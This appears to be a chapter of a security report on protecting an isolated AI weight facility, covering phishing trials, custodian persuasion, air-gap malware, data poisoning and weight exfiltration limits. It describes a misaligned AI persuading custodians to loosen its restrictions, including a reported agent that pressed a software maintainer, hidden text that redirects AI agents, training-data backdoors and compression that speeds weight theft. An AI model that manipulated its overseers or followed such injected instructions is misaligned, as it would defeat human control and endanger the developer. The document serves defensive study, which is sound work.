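*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an eight-month trial at UC San Diego Health. During 2023, the hospital system sent more than 19,500 employees ten different fake phishing messages, about one a month. It randomly assigned the employees to five groups. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page, so they never learned it was a test. In the other four groups, those who clicked saw a training page that was either generic or tailored to the message, and either static or interactive.

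Training lowered the average failure rate by only 2 per cent. The message made a much larger difference. Only 1 to 2 per cent of recipients clicked on the dullest lures, while more than 30 per cent clicked on the most effective. A company that sends a hard test in January and an easy one in June will therefore see its failure rate fall sharply even if its staff have learned nothing. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between failing a test and how recently an employee had taken the compulsory annual security course.

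They give two reasons for the weak effect. First, only people who click get the training, about 10 per cent of recipients in a typical test. Second, those who saw a training page mostly ignored it. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24 per cent of users completed the material. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later lure, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

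Over the whole trial, more than 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once. Simple arithmetic suggests that they were not an unusually gullible group. If every employee had an independent 10 per cent chance of clicking in each of eight monthly tests, the share who clicked at least once would be

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57 per cent.

This comparison is rough because the lures differed so much, but it fits another finding from the trial, that avoiding one lure poorly predicted avoiding the next.

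Other controlled studies had similar results. Lain and colleagues, in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), followed about 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and showed a voluntary training page to half of those who clicked. In the trained group, 801 people clicked on two or more messages, against 647 in the untrained group, so the training may have made matters worse. In a smaller study by the same researchers, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training brought a small improvement. But Ho and colleagues point out that the trained employees did no better than others who had received only an email warning of consequences for future failures, which suggests that the benefit came from the reminder rather than the lesson. Lain and colleagues also found that training can leave employees overconfident.

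Earlier research on training was more positive, but much of it took place in laboratories, where volunteers know they are being tested, and several workplace studies compared results over time without an untrained control group. People also forget what they learn. In some studies, scores on security quizzes fell back to their starting level after four or five months.

The effect on a small site is easy to calculate. Suppose an attacker sends one message to each of the 50 custodians, and each has an independent chance p of falling for it. The chance that at least one does is

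1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

At p = 10 per cent, the chance that at least one person clicks is 99.5 per cent. If training cut p to 8 per cent, that chance would still be 98.5 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, which few workforces could sustain against good lures, the attacker would succeed 39 per cent of the time. The operator therefore has to assume that someone will click, and design the site so that one click gains the attacker little.

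### The case against blaming users

Researchers in usable security, who study how security rules fit the way people work, have argued for decades that blaming careless users draws attention away from badly designed procedures. In the classic paper on the subject, *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse found that employees mishandled passwords largely because the rules did not fit their work. On this view, a company sets its staff an impossible task if it tells them never to click on suspicious links while its own personnel department sends them links to outside websites.

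The phishing trials support much of this argument. Most of the hospital's employees clicked on a phishing link at some point, whereas if a few careless people were the problem, one would expect the same individuals to fail repeatedly and most of their colleagues never to fail. The failure rate also depended far more on the message than on training. A doctor or nurse who has to deal with dozens of emails between patients cannot examine each sender's address, and telling her to be more vigilant doesn't give her more time.

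None of the trials compared training with a redesigned process, so they do not show that better procedures would work. They also don't show that employees' choices are irrelevant. Even a well-designed procedure depends on people following it, and an employee who props open a secure door to save a few steps has chosen to do so. But the operator can ask why those steps are there. The rule is probably at fault if most staff break it. Talking to the employee makes more sense when only one person breaks a rule that everyone else finds easy to follow.

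Training is still useful at an isolated facility, though for fewer things than companies often claim. Staff can learn what a procedure requires, how to refuse a request politely and whom to tell when something seems wrong, and they can practise until these are routine. This is easier than learning to recognise every false message, and it keeps working when the attackers' messages improve.

### When the AI system does the persuading

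The people who run an isolated AI facility also talk to the system they guard. If that system were misaligned, it might try to persuade a custodian to loosen its restrictions. It would not need to pretend to be someone else, because the custodian would know what she was talking to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to test whether an AI could persuade a person to release it with a 2002 role-play called the AI-box experiment. In each of two games, he played an AI confined to a sealed computer, and a volunteer who was sure he could resist played the gatekeeper. They talked by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not let the AI out by the end, Yudkowsky would pay him $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let it out.

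After the second game he wrote a fuller set of rules. The person playing the AI may lie and manipulate but may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI voluntarily. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking and may not consult anyone. If the gatekeeper asks to test something the AI has provided, the AI's player decides what the test shows. The players may reveal who won but not what they said.

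Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. Other players have had mixed results. Tuxedage reports a win as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, but says that gatekeepers should win by default and that any exception is a statistical anomaly. The player in *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* lost to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

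These games prove little, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He won three of five games, and even if his opponents had been a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for his true success rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample was not random, because he chose people with a strong interest in the question. Because the transcripts are secret, nobody else can judge whether the winning arguments would work on a trained custodian or only on someone who enjoys thought experiments. The stakes were also small enough that a gatekeeper could give in out of curiosity.

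The rules make persuasion look harder in some ways and easier in others than it would be in a real facility. A human playing for a few hours is a weak substitute for an AI far more capable than any person, which might have months to learn about its guards. But the gatekeeper lacks defences that a real custodian would have. One commenter on the later game said he would respond to a plausible argument from a real AI by thinking about it overnight and asking other smart people, which the rules forbid. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI has to convince a whole committee, which would be a more useful test for a facility where no one can act alone.

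The best evidence about current systems comes from controlled experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

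| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, and a say in choosing the issues | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues 7 days in advance | 5.9 |

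The debaters included four world champions, and the top prize was £1,000. Forty-three debaters later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. When measured within each study, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as a human's. Without that limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

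Much of the advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims was closely correlated with how far people changed their minds. Whether the claims were true mattered much less. Participants mostly couldn't tell when a partner was giving them false information, so a custodian shouldn't rely on her own sense of whether the AI is honest.

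The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to the AI, talked to one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm, or had an unrelated chat, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had the unrelated chat, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than those who had the unrelated chat.

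Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one.

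These results show that AI systems can be more persuasive than skilled people in a text conversation with a stranger, but not that an AI could get a custodian to break a rule. The participants had no duty to resist, no colleague to consult and nothing to lose by changing their minds. Moving someone's view of a government policy by 13 points out of 100 is very different from getting her to do something that could end her career or put her in prison. The study also didn't train anyone to resist persuasion, so it gives no evidence of how well such training would work.

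The experiments could also understate the risk. A custodian may talk to the same system every working day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The AI might also ask for something less drastic than its release. Custodians make many small judgements, such as whether an alert is a false alarm or whether a repair can wait until Monday, and a shift in opinion may be enough to change one of them. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressed the maintainer of a real software project to cooperate with it, and that he refused.

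The finding about speed suggests that an operator could limit the length and frequency of the messages a model sends to people with power over its restrictions. Such limits reduced the model's persuasiveness to that of a well-prepared human debater, so they would lessen the danger without removing it. A more basic protection is to prevent a custodian from changing a restriction until she has left the terminal, written down her reasons and discussed them with someone who has not talked to the model. Winning an argument with her would then not be enough for the model to get the restriction changed.

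### Checks that do not rely on spotting a lie

People cannot reliably recognise a good deception, so the most useful procedures work even when the employee is completely deceived. Companies already use the procedures described here, but AI developers have mostly not disclosed how strictly they apply them to staff with access to weights.

A call-back is the simplest check. When a request arrives by phone, email or video, the employee ends the conversation, looks up the supposed sender in the company directory and calls the number listed there, never one that came with the request. She acts only if that person confirms having made the request. Even a perfect copy of the director's voice doesn't help the attacker then, because the call goes to the real director. At Arup, such a call would probably have exposed the fraud.

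The check fails if an attacker can edit the directory or has taken over the director's phone line, because the call will then reach the attacker. The operator therefore has to restrict who can change the numbers and treat a recent change as a warning sign. For the most sensitive requests, such as adding a visitor to the enclave's entry list, the two people can meet face to face.

Phishing-resistant login keys protect passwords in a similar way. Verizon advises companies to use multifactor authentication, which requires something beyond a password, but some versions are easy to get around. If the second factor is a six-digit code, an employee who believes a fake login page is real will type the code into it, and the attacker can enter it on the real site before it expires.

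An employee who uses a login key has no code to give away. The key is a small device, or a chip inside the computer, that stores a secret number that never leaves it. At login, the site sends a random challenge. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to, and the key signs the challenge and address with its secret number. The real site then checks the signature. On a fake page, the address is wrong, so the key either does not sign or produces a signature that the real site rejects. The attacker therefore cannot log in as the employee, even if the page fools her completely.

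An attacker who can't defeat the key may try to replace it by calling the help desk, saying that he has lost his key and asking to register a new one. If the help desk believes him and agrees, the key provides little protection. At an isolated site, where staff have to come in anyway, the operator can require anyone who loses a key to collect the replacement in person from someone who checks their identity. Login keys also don't protect against requests that involve no login, such as a visitor asking to be let through a door or a stranger handing over a USB drive.

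Both measures fail if people can make exceptions. Suppose a site handles 1,000 access requests a month and waives the call-back for the 10 most urgent. Although the exception covers only 1 per cent of honest requests, an attacker could use it every time by claiming that the request is urgent. An exception for senior managers has the same weakness, because an attacker can claim to be one. A real emergency needs its own procedure, agreed in advance, with a duty officer who can answer a call-back at any hour.

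The rule also has to protect the person who applies it. A guard who turns away the chief executive for failing a check needs to know that his job is safe. Senior managers can reassure him by submitting to the same checks and thanking the people who carry them out. If they lose their temper instead, staff will learn to give in to anger, and an impostor can exploit that.

A call-back confirms who made a request, but not whether the request is a good idea. If someone has deceived or bribed the director, she will confirm the instruction when called. For the most dangerous actions, a site therefore also needs dual authorisation, in which a second person with the standing to refuse her must approve the command before it runs.

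## Drives, devices and data carried across the air gap

Isolated systems depend on *injected media*, meaning drives, devices, files or data that people bring in from outside. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that USB sticks are the most common way to move data in and out of air-gapped networks. An attacker who cannot reach the computers over a network can therefore hide malicious code in something staff already plan to carry in. Even a custodian who verifies every caller and resists every argument can connect an infected drive, because the drive looks normal to her.

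### One delivery, step by step

Suppose the supplier of the illustrative site's cooling pumps issues new control software, and a technician brings it in on a USB drive. An attack through this delivery needs a source of malicious code, a carrier to bring it in, a connection to the site's systems and a way to run the code. If the aim is theft, it also needs a way to get the stolen data out. The site can interrupt the attack at each of these steps.

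Malware that crosses an air gap usually starts on an ordinary office computer. *Jumping the Air Gap*, a 2021 study by the security company ESET, compared 17 sets of malware built for air-gapped networks. Where investigators know how the attackers infected the first internet-connected computer, they used familiar methods such as malicious email attachments, links and worms that spread by USB drive. The site can't secure every supplier's office, but it can download updates on a computer that handles no email and check the supplier's digital signature, which shows whether anyone has altered the file since the supplier signed it. The signature doesn't help if the attacker got into the supplier's own update system, as in the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and used a software company's official updates to plant backdoors in 18,000 organisations.

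Malware on an infected computer typically copies itself on to a drive when someone inserts one, and a technician then carries the drive past the guards. The site can refuse visitors' drives and copy only the file it needs on to its own drive.

The technician then connects the drive to a machine inside. A blocked port would stop him, and so would a rule that all media enter through one supervised machine.

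Connecting a drive should not by itself run anything on it, but ESET found three ways malware on a drive gets started. Some malware exploits a flaw in the operating system to run without any user action. Some relies on an employee opening a decoy document or an altered installer, and some needs an accomplice to start it on purpose. In a weight enclave, the draft standard's rule that only tested and signed code may run would block an altered installer, but an attacker could still exploit a flaw in an approved program.

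To steal data, the malware hides files on the drive and sends them to the attacker when someone next connects the drive to an outside computer. About half of the 17 sets could only send data out this way, while the others could also receive commands. The site can block this route out by never letting a drive leave once it has been inside, though that won't prevent sabotage.

### Stuxnet and agent.btz

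Stuxnet, the best-known attack on an isolated site, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. One version exploited a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, so its code ran when an engineer opened the folder on an infected drive. According to Nevo, Stuxnet used at least four previously unreported flaws, and it could also spread through shared network folders and printers. Once it reached a computer that programmed the plant's industrial controllers, it changed their instructions so that the centrifuges ran at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

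Journalists have reported that a recruited insider helped get the Stuxnet code into Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. In 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk wrote for Yahoo News that Dutch intelligence, at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad, had recruited an Iranian engineer who supplied information about the plant and got the code inside on a flash drive. In January 2024 Modderkolk's newspaper, *de Volkskrant*, instead named a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, as the insider and suggested that the code had come in with water pumps he installed. Some security experts doubted that the pumps had carried it.

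Both accounts rely on unnamed intelligence sources. Their shared claim that Dutch intelligence recruited someone with access to the site is credible but unconfirmed. The details are less certain, because the accounts disagree about who the man was and what he carried. Later versions of Stuxnet seem to have got in without such help, by infecting the computers of Iranian contractors who worked on industrial control systems and may have unknowingly carried the code in.

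In 2008 a worm called agent.btz infected US military networks. Someone at a US base in the Middle East had inserted an infected flash drive into a laptop attached to the network of Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. The worm spread undetected to other networks, both classified and unclassified, and the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it. Guri, an air-gap researcher at Ben-Gurion University, repeated the popular story in a 2018 talk that someone had left the drive in a car park, but this detail is poorly documented. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive. Some experts blame the hacking group Turla, though the security company ESET notes that others are not convinced.

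The military responded in November 2008 by banning removable media from its networks. It relaxed the ban in early 2010 to allow limited use of approved drives for essential work. Around the same time, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, was able to copy hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents on to rewritable CDs because, despite the ban, the computers she used could still write discs.

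### Malware built for isolated networks

The 17 sets of malware ESET studied span about 15 years, and four of them became known in the first half of 2020. All 17 targeted Windows and used USB drives to move data across the air gap. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' autorun feature, either to get in or to spread once inside. All were built for espionage, though at least one could also carry out sabotage.

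Most of the sets let an attacker work entirely remotely by infecting an outside computer and relying on an unwitting employee to carry drives back and forth. In the rarer cases, no internet-connected computer was involved, and all the evidence pointed to someone on site who prepared the drive, ran the code and collected the results. Vetting and supervision can catch that accomplice, but probably not the unwitting employee.

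Researchers have demonstrated many stranger ways to get data out of an isolated computer, such as through the radio signals its parts emit, but ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that used one. In Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, ESET's lead researcher on the study called USB drives the only point of entry ever observed and advised organisations to concentrate on them.

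This is good advice about where to start, but attackers may use other routes that the study missed. Security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send back over the internet, and an isolated network sends none. Several of the 17 were active for years before anyone exposed them, and ESET knew three of them only from leaked documents. The study also covered only malware with a hidden channel across the gap, so it left out chips tampered with before delivery.

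Many of the attacks exploited flaws for which a patch already existed. An isolated site that delays updates remains vulnerable to such attacks, but each update brought in from outside also carries risk. The site can reduce both risks by bringing in updates on a fixed schedule through one well-guarded entry point.

Such attacks have continued since the study. In October 2024 ESET described a group it calls GoldenJackal. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that the group had used USB drives to steal data from air-gapped government systems in Europe at least three times. Nobody has established how the group first got into its targets, according to CPO Magazine. An ESET researcher quoted in TechFinitive's *GoldenJackal attacks prove that air-gapped security still isn’t enough* could not link the group to a particular state, and said that breaching an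 air-gapped network takes far more resources than breaching a connected one. An air gap therefore keeps out many attackers, but not the well-funded ones SL5 is meant to stop.

### Drives that people find

An attacker who has no supplier to infect can leave drives where employees will pick them up. To test this, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues left 297 drives at the University of Illinois in April 2015, in car parks, corridors, classrooms, common areas and outdoors (*Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, 2016). Some had keys attached, some had a return address, some were labelled "confidential" or as exam solutions, and some were plain. The files linked to an image on the researchers' server, which recorded when someone opened a file on an internet-connected computer.

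People took 290 of the drives (98 per cent) and opened files on 135 (45 per cent). The first opening came within six minutes of a drop, and the median time was 6.9 hours. Tempting labels did not significantly change how often people opened files. People opened files on only 29 per cent of the drives with a return address, against 45 per cent of the plain ones, perhaps because they could contact the owner directly, but the difference could be due to chance. Of the 62 people who answered a survey afterwards, 68 per cent said they had wanted to return the drive, and the same share had taken no precautions. Five had deliberately used a computer that was not their own or that they were willing to sacrifice, and one of these chose a university machine.

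Tischer and colleagues put the success rate between 45 and 98 per cent. The lower figure counts only drives on which someone opened a file, so it could miss drives that were connected without a file being opened. The upper figure counts the 290 drives that people took, out of 297, and is too high because it assumes that all of them were connected. People returned 54 drives, and the researchers counted 36 of those as never connected. Excluding those 36 lowers the maximum to (290 − 36) ÷ 297, or about 86 per cent.

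Most of the people in the experiment were probably students, who worked under no ban on outside drives and risked little by connecting one. Custodians at an isolated site should connect far fewer. Rates also vary widely between studies. In an earlier test commissioned by the trade association CompTIA, people in public places in four US cities opened only 17 per cent of the drives. But as with phishing, an attacker needs only one success. Even at 17 per cent, ten independent attempts would have about an 84 per cent chance (1 − 0.83¹⁰) of producing at least one.

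Staff who would never connect an unfamiliar drive may still borrow a cable. RAND notes that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Nevo said the cable conceals a small computer that can communicate wirelessly with its owner. He was sure someone would use such a cable if an attacker left it on a technology company's cable shelf, though he knew of no confirmed attack.

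### Files that act when a model reads them

Conventional malware has to run as a program, so an ordinary text file is fairly safe on a computer that runs only approved programs. An AI model weakens this protection, because the text it reads can change what it does. A sentence hidden in a document may cause an AI agent to ignore its instructions. A code comment may be worded to get an AI reviewer to approve the code. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can cause a model to misread an image.

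An attacker who gets poisoned examples into a training set can plant a backdoor that someone triggers months after the drive that carried the data is gone. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of several sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the result does not show that a more dangerous one would be as easy to plant.

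Thiergart and colleagues treat all such content as malicious code. Under their draft, everything from outside would first go to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools would screen it for poisoned examples, attempts to override a model's instructions and other hostile inputs. This screening would cover text, code, configuration files, images, audio and video, regardless of their intended use, with stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data. Content that passed could move inside. Anything the tools flagged or couldn't process would stay in quarantine until a person reviewed it, although a developer with too much to review could check only a sample.

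The draft's overview implies that people review all incoming data, but the detailed requirement covers only items that the tools quarantine as suspicious. A hostile document that the tools fail to flag would therefore enter without human review. The tools may be AI models themselves, in which case an attacker can design content that they misclassify as safe.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how hard the task is. Suppose a developer brings in 10 million documents, of which an attacker has poisoned 2,500. If the tools catch 90 per cent of the poisoned documents and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the rest, they will send

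0.9 × 2,500 + 0.01 × 9,997,500 ≈ 102,000

documents to the reviewers. At a minute each, that is about 1,700 hours of work, and 250 poisoned documents would still get through. The attacker does run a risk, because more than 2,000 similar documents in quarantine might alert the reviewers and lead them to reject the whole batch. But a poisoned document can look harmless to a person too, especially if the reviewer doesn't know the trigger.

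The draft calls detection an open research problem and says that "best-available defensive measures are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". It recommends that developers fund research into better tools, but says that the necessary breakthroughs may not come. In the meantime, developers would keep samples of attacks and record which version of the tools had screened each item, so that they could screen it again when the tools improved. Screening training data again may be too late to prevent harm, since the model has already been trained on the poisoned data, but it would at least show the developer which models to distrust.

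Because screening is weak, security also depends on what a deceived model can do. The draft would let AI models write and run research experiments, but only in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. A model that followed a hidden instruction there would have no direct access to the weights, which limits the damage from one bad document. The model could still do bad research unnoticed.

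### How long the weights take to leave

The draft's physical cap on outgoing data is meant to work even if every attempt at detection fails. The time T needed to send a model out is

T = M ÷ (c × R),

where M is its size in bits, c the factor by which the thief has compressed it and R the speed of the line. For the illustrative 2-terabyte model, M is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Raising the speed from one megabit per second to one gigabit cuts the time from about 185 days to 4.4 hours.

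| Copy of the model | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 4.4 hours |
| Compressed 16-fold | 125 gigabytes | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| Compressed 100-fold | 20 gigabytes | 1.9 days | 2.7 minutes |

These are minimum times, because legitimate traffic takes up part of the line and a thief who used all the rest would be conspicuous.

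The compression factors come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Developers usually compress a model at most about fourfold, to keep it running efficiently. A thief can compress it much further and then repair the damage with extra training. The researchers cut a model of 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it on a billion tokens (fragments of words), about 0.01 per cent of the amount used in its original training. Its accuracy on a standard test of knowledge fell by only 1.6 per cent. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold.

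The evidence for larger models is thinner. A 7-billion-parameter model, compressed to 1.52 bits per weight and retrained much less, scored 48.5 on the same test, whereas its developer had reported about 70 for the original. The most extreme figures rest partly on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals. That measurement suggests larger models may be easier to compress, but it doesn't show how well the restored model would work. Basing a cap on the uncompressed size would still be unwise.

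To allow for 100-fold compression and keep the minimum at 185 days, the site would have to limit the line to 10 kilobits per second, roughly a page of text every two or three seconds. That may be enough for a few researchers, but not for thousands of AI agents reporting their results. The draft suggests ways to send less, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results inside the enclave first. It sets no figure for the cap and assumes that the model is much larger than the output the site needs to send. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap to apply, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

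### Why the cap creates couriers

The cap also applies to the developer's own transfers, so under the draft the larger ones leave on encrypted drives. The draft also forbids a direct network connection between separate weight enclaves, so a developer that wants to run a newly trained model at a second site would have to send someone there with a drive. The draft mentions, as a speculative possibility, training one model at several sites that exchange updates by courier every day.

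Carrying the weights out of the building would then become a routine part of someone's job. A guard who saw a custodian leave with a drive could no longer assume something was wrong, and would have to know whether the drive, the person and the journey were authorised. If the site sent out a drive every day and lost track of one in a thousand, it would lose one about every three years.

Encryption limits the harm if the key never travels with the drive. Each enclave can keep its keys in tamper-resistant hardware, so the courier cannot read the data he carries. But someone can copy the drive in transit without leaving a trace and keep the copy until he can get the key. An attacker might also swap the drive for an infected one. The receiving site can reject a false file by checking its signature, but only after connecting the drive, so it also needs a numbered seal on the case and an independent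 message giving the seal's number. The draft asks only for "appropriate physical safeguards" without specifying them.

### Controls on media and their weaknesses

ESET calls removing or disabling USB ports on every isolated machine the "ultimate protection". For sites that cannot do this, it suggests keeping working ports only where they are essential. Keyboards and maintenance tools often need a port, and an administrator can reverse a software-only block. RAND's SL5 benchmark would forbid staff from connecting an outside device even to fix a critical fault, so the site would have to accept a longer outage. Blocking ports also doesn't stop a technician from opening a server and removing the disk.

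A scanning station is a separate computer that checks each drive before anyone uses it inside. It can find known malware but may miss code written for one target. Attackers can also alter a drive's built-in software so that it acts as a keyboard and types commands, which a scan of the files won't detect. The station can itself spread malware, since every drive passes through it. It is safer to copy only the necessary files on to a new drive and to restore the station regularly from a clean copy. Even approved drives need these precautions. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *Tick Group Weaponized Secure USB Drives to Target Air-Gapped Critical Systems* describes how spies compromised a type of secure drive made by a South Korean defence company.

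One-way links, or data diodes, can replace many inbound drives. A typical diode has a light source on one side and a sensor on the other, and no way to send a signal back. Malware that came in over the link could not use it to send data out, but it could still do damage inside. The diode also would not stop a poisoned training file, and the sender gets no confirmation that a file has arrived intact. If the site installs a second diode to send results out, the pair allows two-way communication, so the second diode needs its own cap on outbound data.

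Write-once discs also close the return path, because malware cannot add stolen files to a disc that staff have filled and finalised. The discs can still carry malware in. The largest common ones hold only 128 gigabytes, so 10 terabytes of training data would take 79 discs. If the machines inside can write discs, a thief could fit the illustrative model, compressed 16-fold, on a single disc.

A custody log records who holds each drive, when it changes hands and which seal is on it. The log can reveal a missing drive and help investigators afterwards, but it can't show whether someone made a copy. A dishonest custodian can also write a false entry, which is one reason for having two people present at each transfer. Someone has to compare the log regularly with the drives in the safe, because records are of little use if nobody reads them. In Ding's case, Google left network records unexamined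 for 19 months.

Exit searches are the last chance to stop a drive from leaving. They work best against large objects and careless people. The illustrative model, compressed 16-fold, would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A guard is unlikely to find one hidden in a shoe or food without an intrusive search. Guards also become less attentive after hundreds of searches that turn up nothing. Entry searches are easier to justify and can catch other things, such as a recorder like the one Alfozan allegedly hid at OpenAI. Equipment needs the same scrutiny as people. A failed disk may still hold readable data, so the site should destroy it in the building, even if it forfeits the manufacturer's free replacement.

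## Manning rules: who must be present, and when

A *manning rule* requires a minimum number of qualified people at a post or in an area, either always or whenever it is open. The operator can rely on it during the hours a custodian spends inside, since a guard who searches bags at the exit sees each custodian for only a minute or two. These rules matter most at a *vital site*, a room or post whose loss or misuse could by itself compromise the facility. At the illustrative site, the vital sites would include the weight enclave, the room where guards watch the alarms, and the safe that holds encrypted drives.

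### What a manning rule specifies

A usable rule specifies the post, the minimum number of people who must staff it and the qualifications each of them needs. It also covers absences. If one of two custodians needs the toilet, either a third person relieves her or both leave and lock the room. At the end of a shift, the outgoing pair stays until the incoming pair has arrived, checked the seals and signed for the room. If someone doesn't turn up, the rule specifies how long the post may stay understaffed, who comes in from home and which work stops until then. Without that last provision, a supervisor who is one person short at 3 a.m. will probably carry on as usual.

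Manning rules are meant to keep a site watched, ensure a fast response, and prevent anyone from acting alone. A rule that serves one of these purposes may do nothing for the others. Keeping a site watched may need only one alert person in front of the alarm screens. A fast response needs people with the right skills or weapons who are close by and free of other duties. Preventing anyone from acting alone requires *two-person integrity*, the rule that two authorised people must be physically present, each able to detect wrongdoing by the other. A guard who cannot read a command line doesn't meet this standard, because he can't tell whether an engineer is testing a server or copying its files. Keeping a room locked and empty also prevents anyone from acting alone in it, but leaves it unwatched.

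### Control rooms and vital areas at US nuclear plants

American nuclear power plants work under some of the most detailed public manning rules. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required little more than a licensed senior operator at the plant. In July 1983 it published a rule, now section 50.54(m) of its regulations, that sets a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators for every shift. A plant with one running reactor needs two of each. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. Plants' standard operating conditions let a crew fall below the minimum for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, provided the plant acts at once to fill the gap.

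An operator needs recent experience as well as a licence to stand a shift. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to stay active. One who falls short must complete at least 40 hours under a licensed colleague's direction before returning. A custodian who rarely enters the enclave would have a similar problem, since she might not recognise an unusual procedure.

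Fixed staffing minimums can become outdated as machines take over more of the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has guidance for reviewing requests for exemptions, partly because automation is likely to change crew sizes. Its newer rules for advanced reactors drop the universal minimum. Instead, applicants describe how people and automation will divide the plant's functions, and the plant must then follow the staffing plan the regulator approved.

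The control-room minimum ensures that enough competent people can respond to an accident. A separate security rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, covers dishonest operators. It requires each plant to run two alarm stations day and night, each with at least one trained operator who has no distracting duties. The plant must ensure that no single attack of the kind it is required to plan for can disable both stations. An operator in one station cannot switch off a sensor or door lock unless the operator in the other knows and agrees.

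Vital areas at a nuclear plant include the control room, the spent-fuel pool and both alarm stations. The plant must lock and alarm these areas when they are empty and admit only people on an access list. But it has to apply a two-person, line-of-sight rule only in response to a credible threat, so an insider who gives no warning would not trigger it. Otherwise, someone with clearance may be alone beside vital equipment, and the plant relies on vetting, fitness-for-duty checks and patrols to prevent misconduct.

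Nuclear practice only partly supports requiring people to work in pairs at all times at an AI facility. A reactor has backup safety systems, so one person with a few minutes alone may not be able to cause a disaster, but a thief in an enclave that holds model weights might need only enough time to make one copy.

To ensure a fast response, the Code of Federal Regulations requires at least ten armed responders inside the plant's protected area at all times, with no duties that could interfere with their response. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed to drop this number and let each plant determine its own. A plant could rely entirely on police or other off-site forces if the regulator agreed beforehand. Detailed rules on access to different parts of a plant, which include the two-person rule, would become voluntary guidance. The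 regulator expects the package, which also covers drug testing and fuel storage, to save a net $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argues that protection would not suffer because plants would still have to detect, assess and stop attackers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) responds that the aim is "simply to save reactor owners money" and that plants would become more vulnerable. The regulator accepted comments on the proposal until 27 July 2026. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the regulator finalised a different rule and called it its first major change to reactor regulations under the same presidential order, so the proposal was probably not yet in force at that point.

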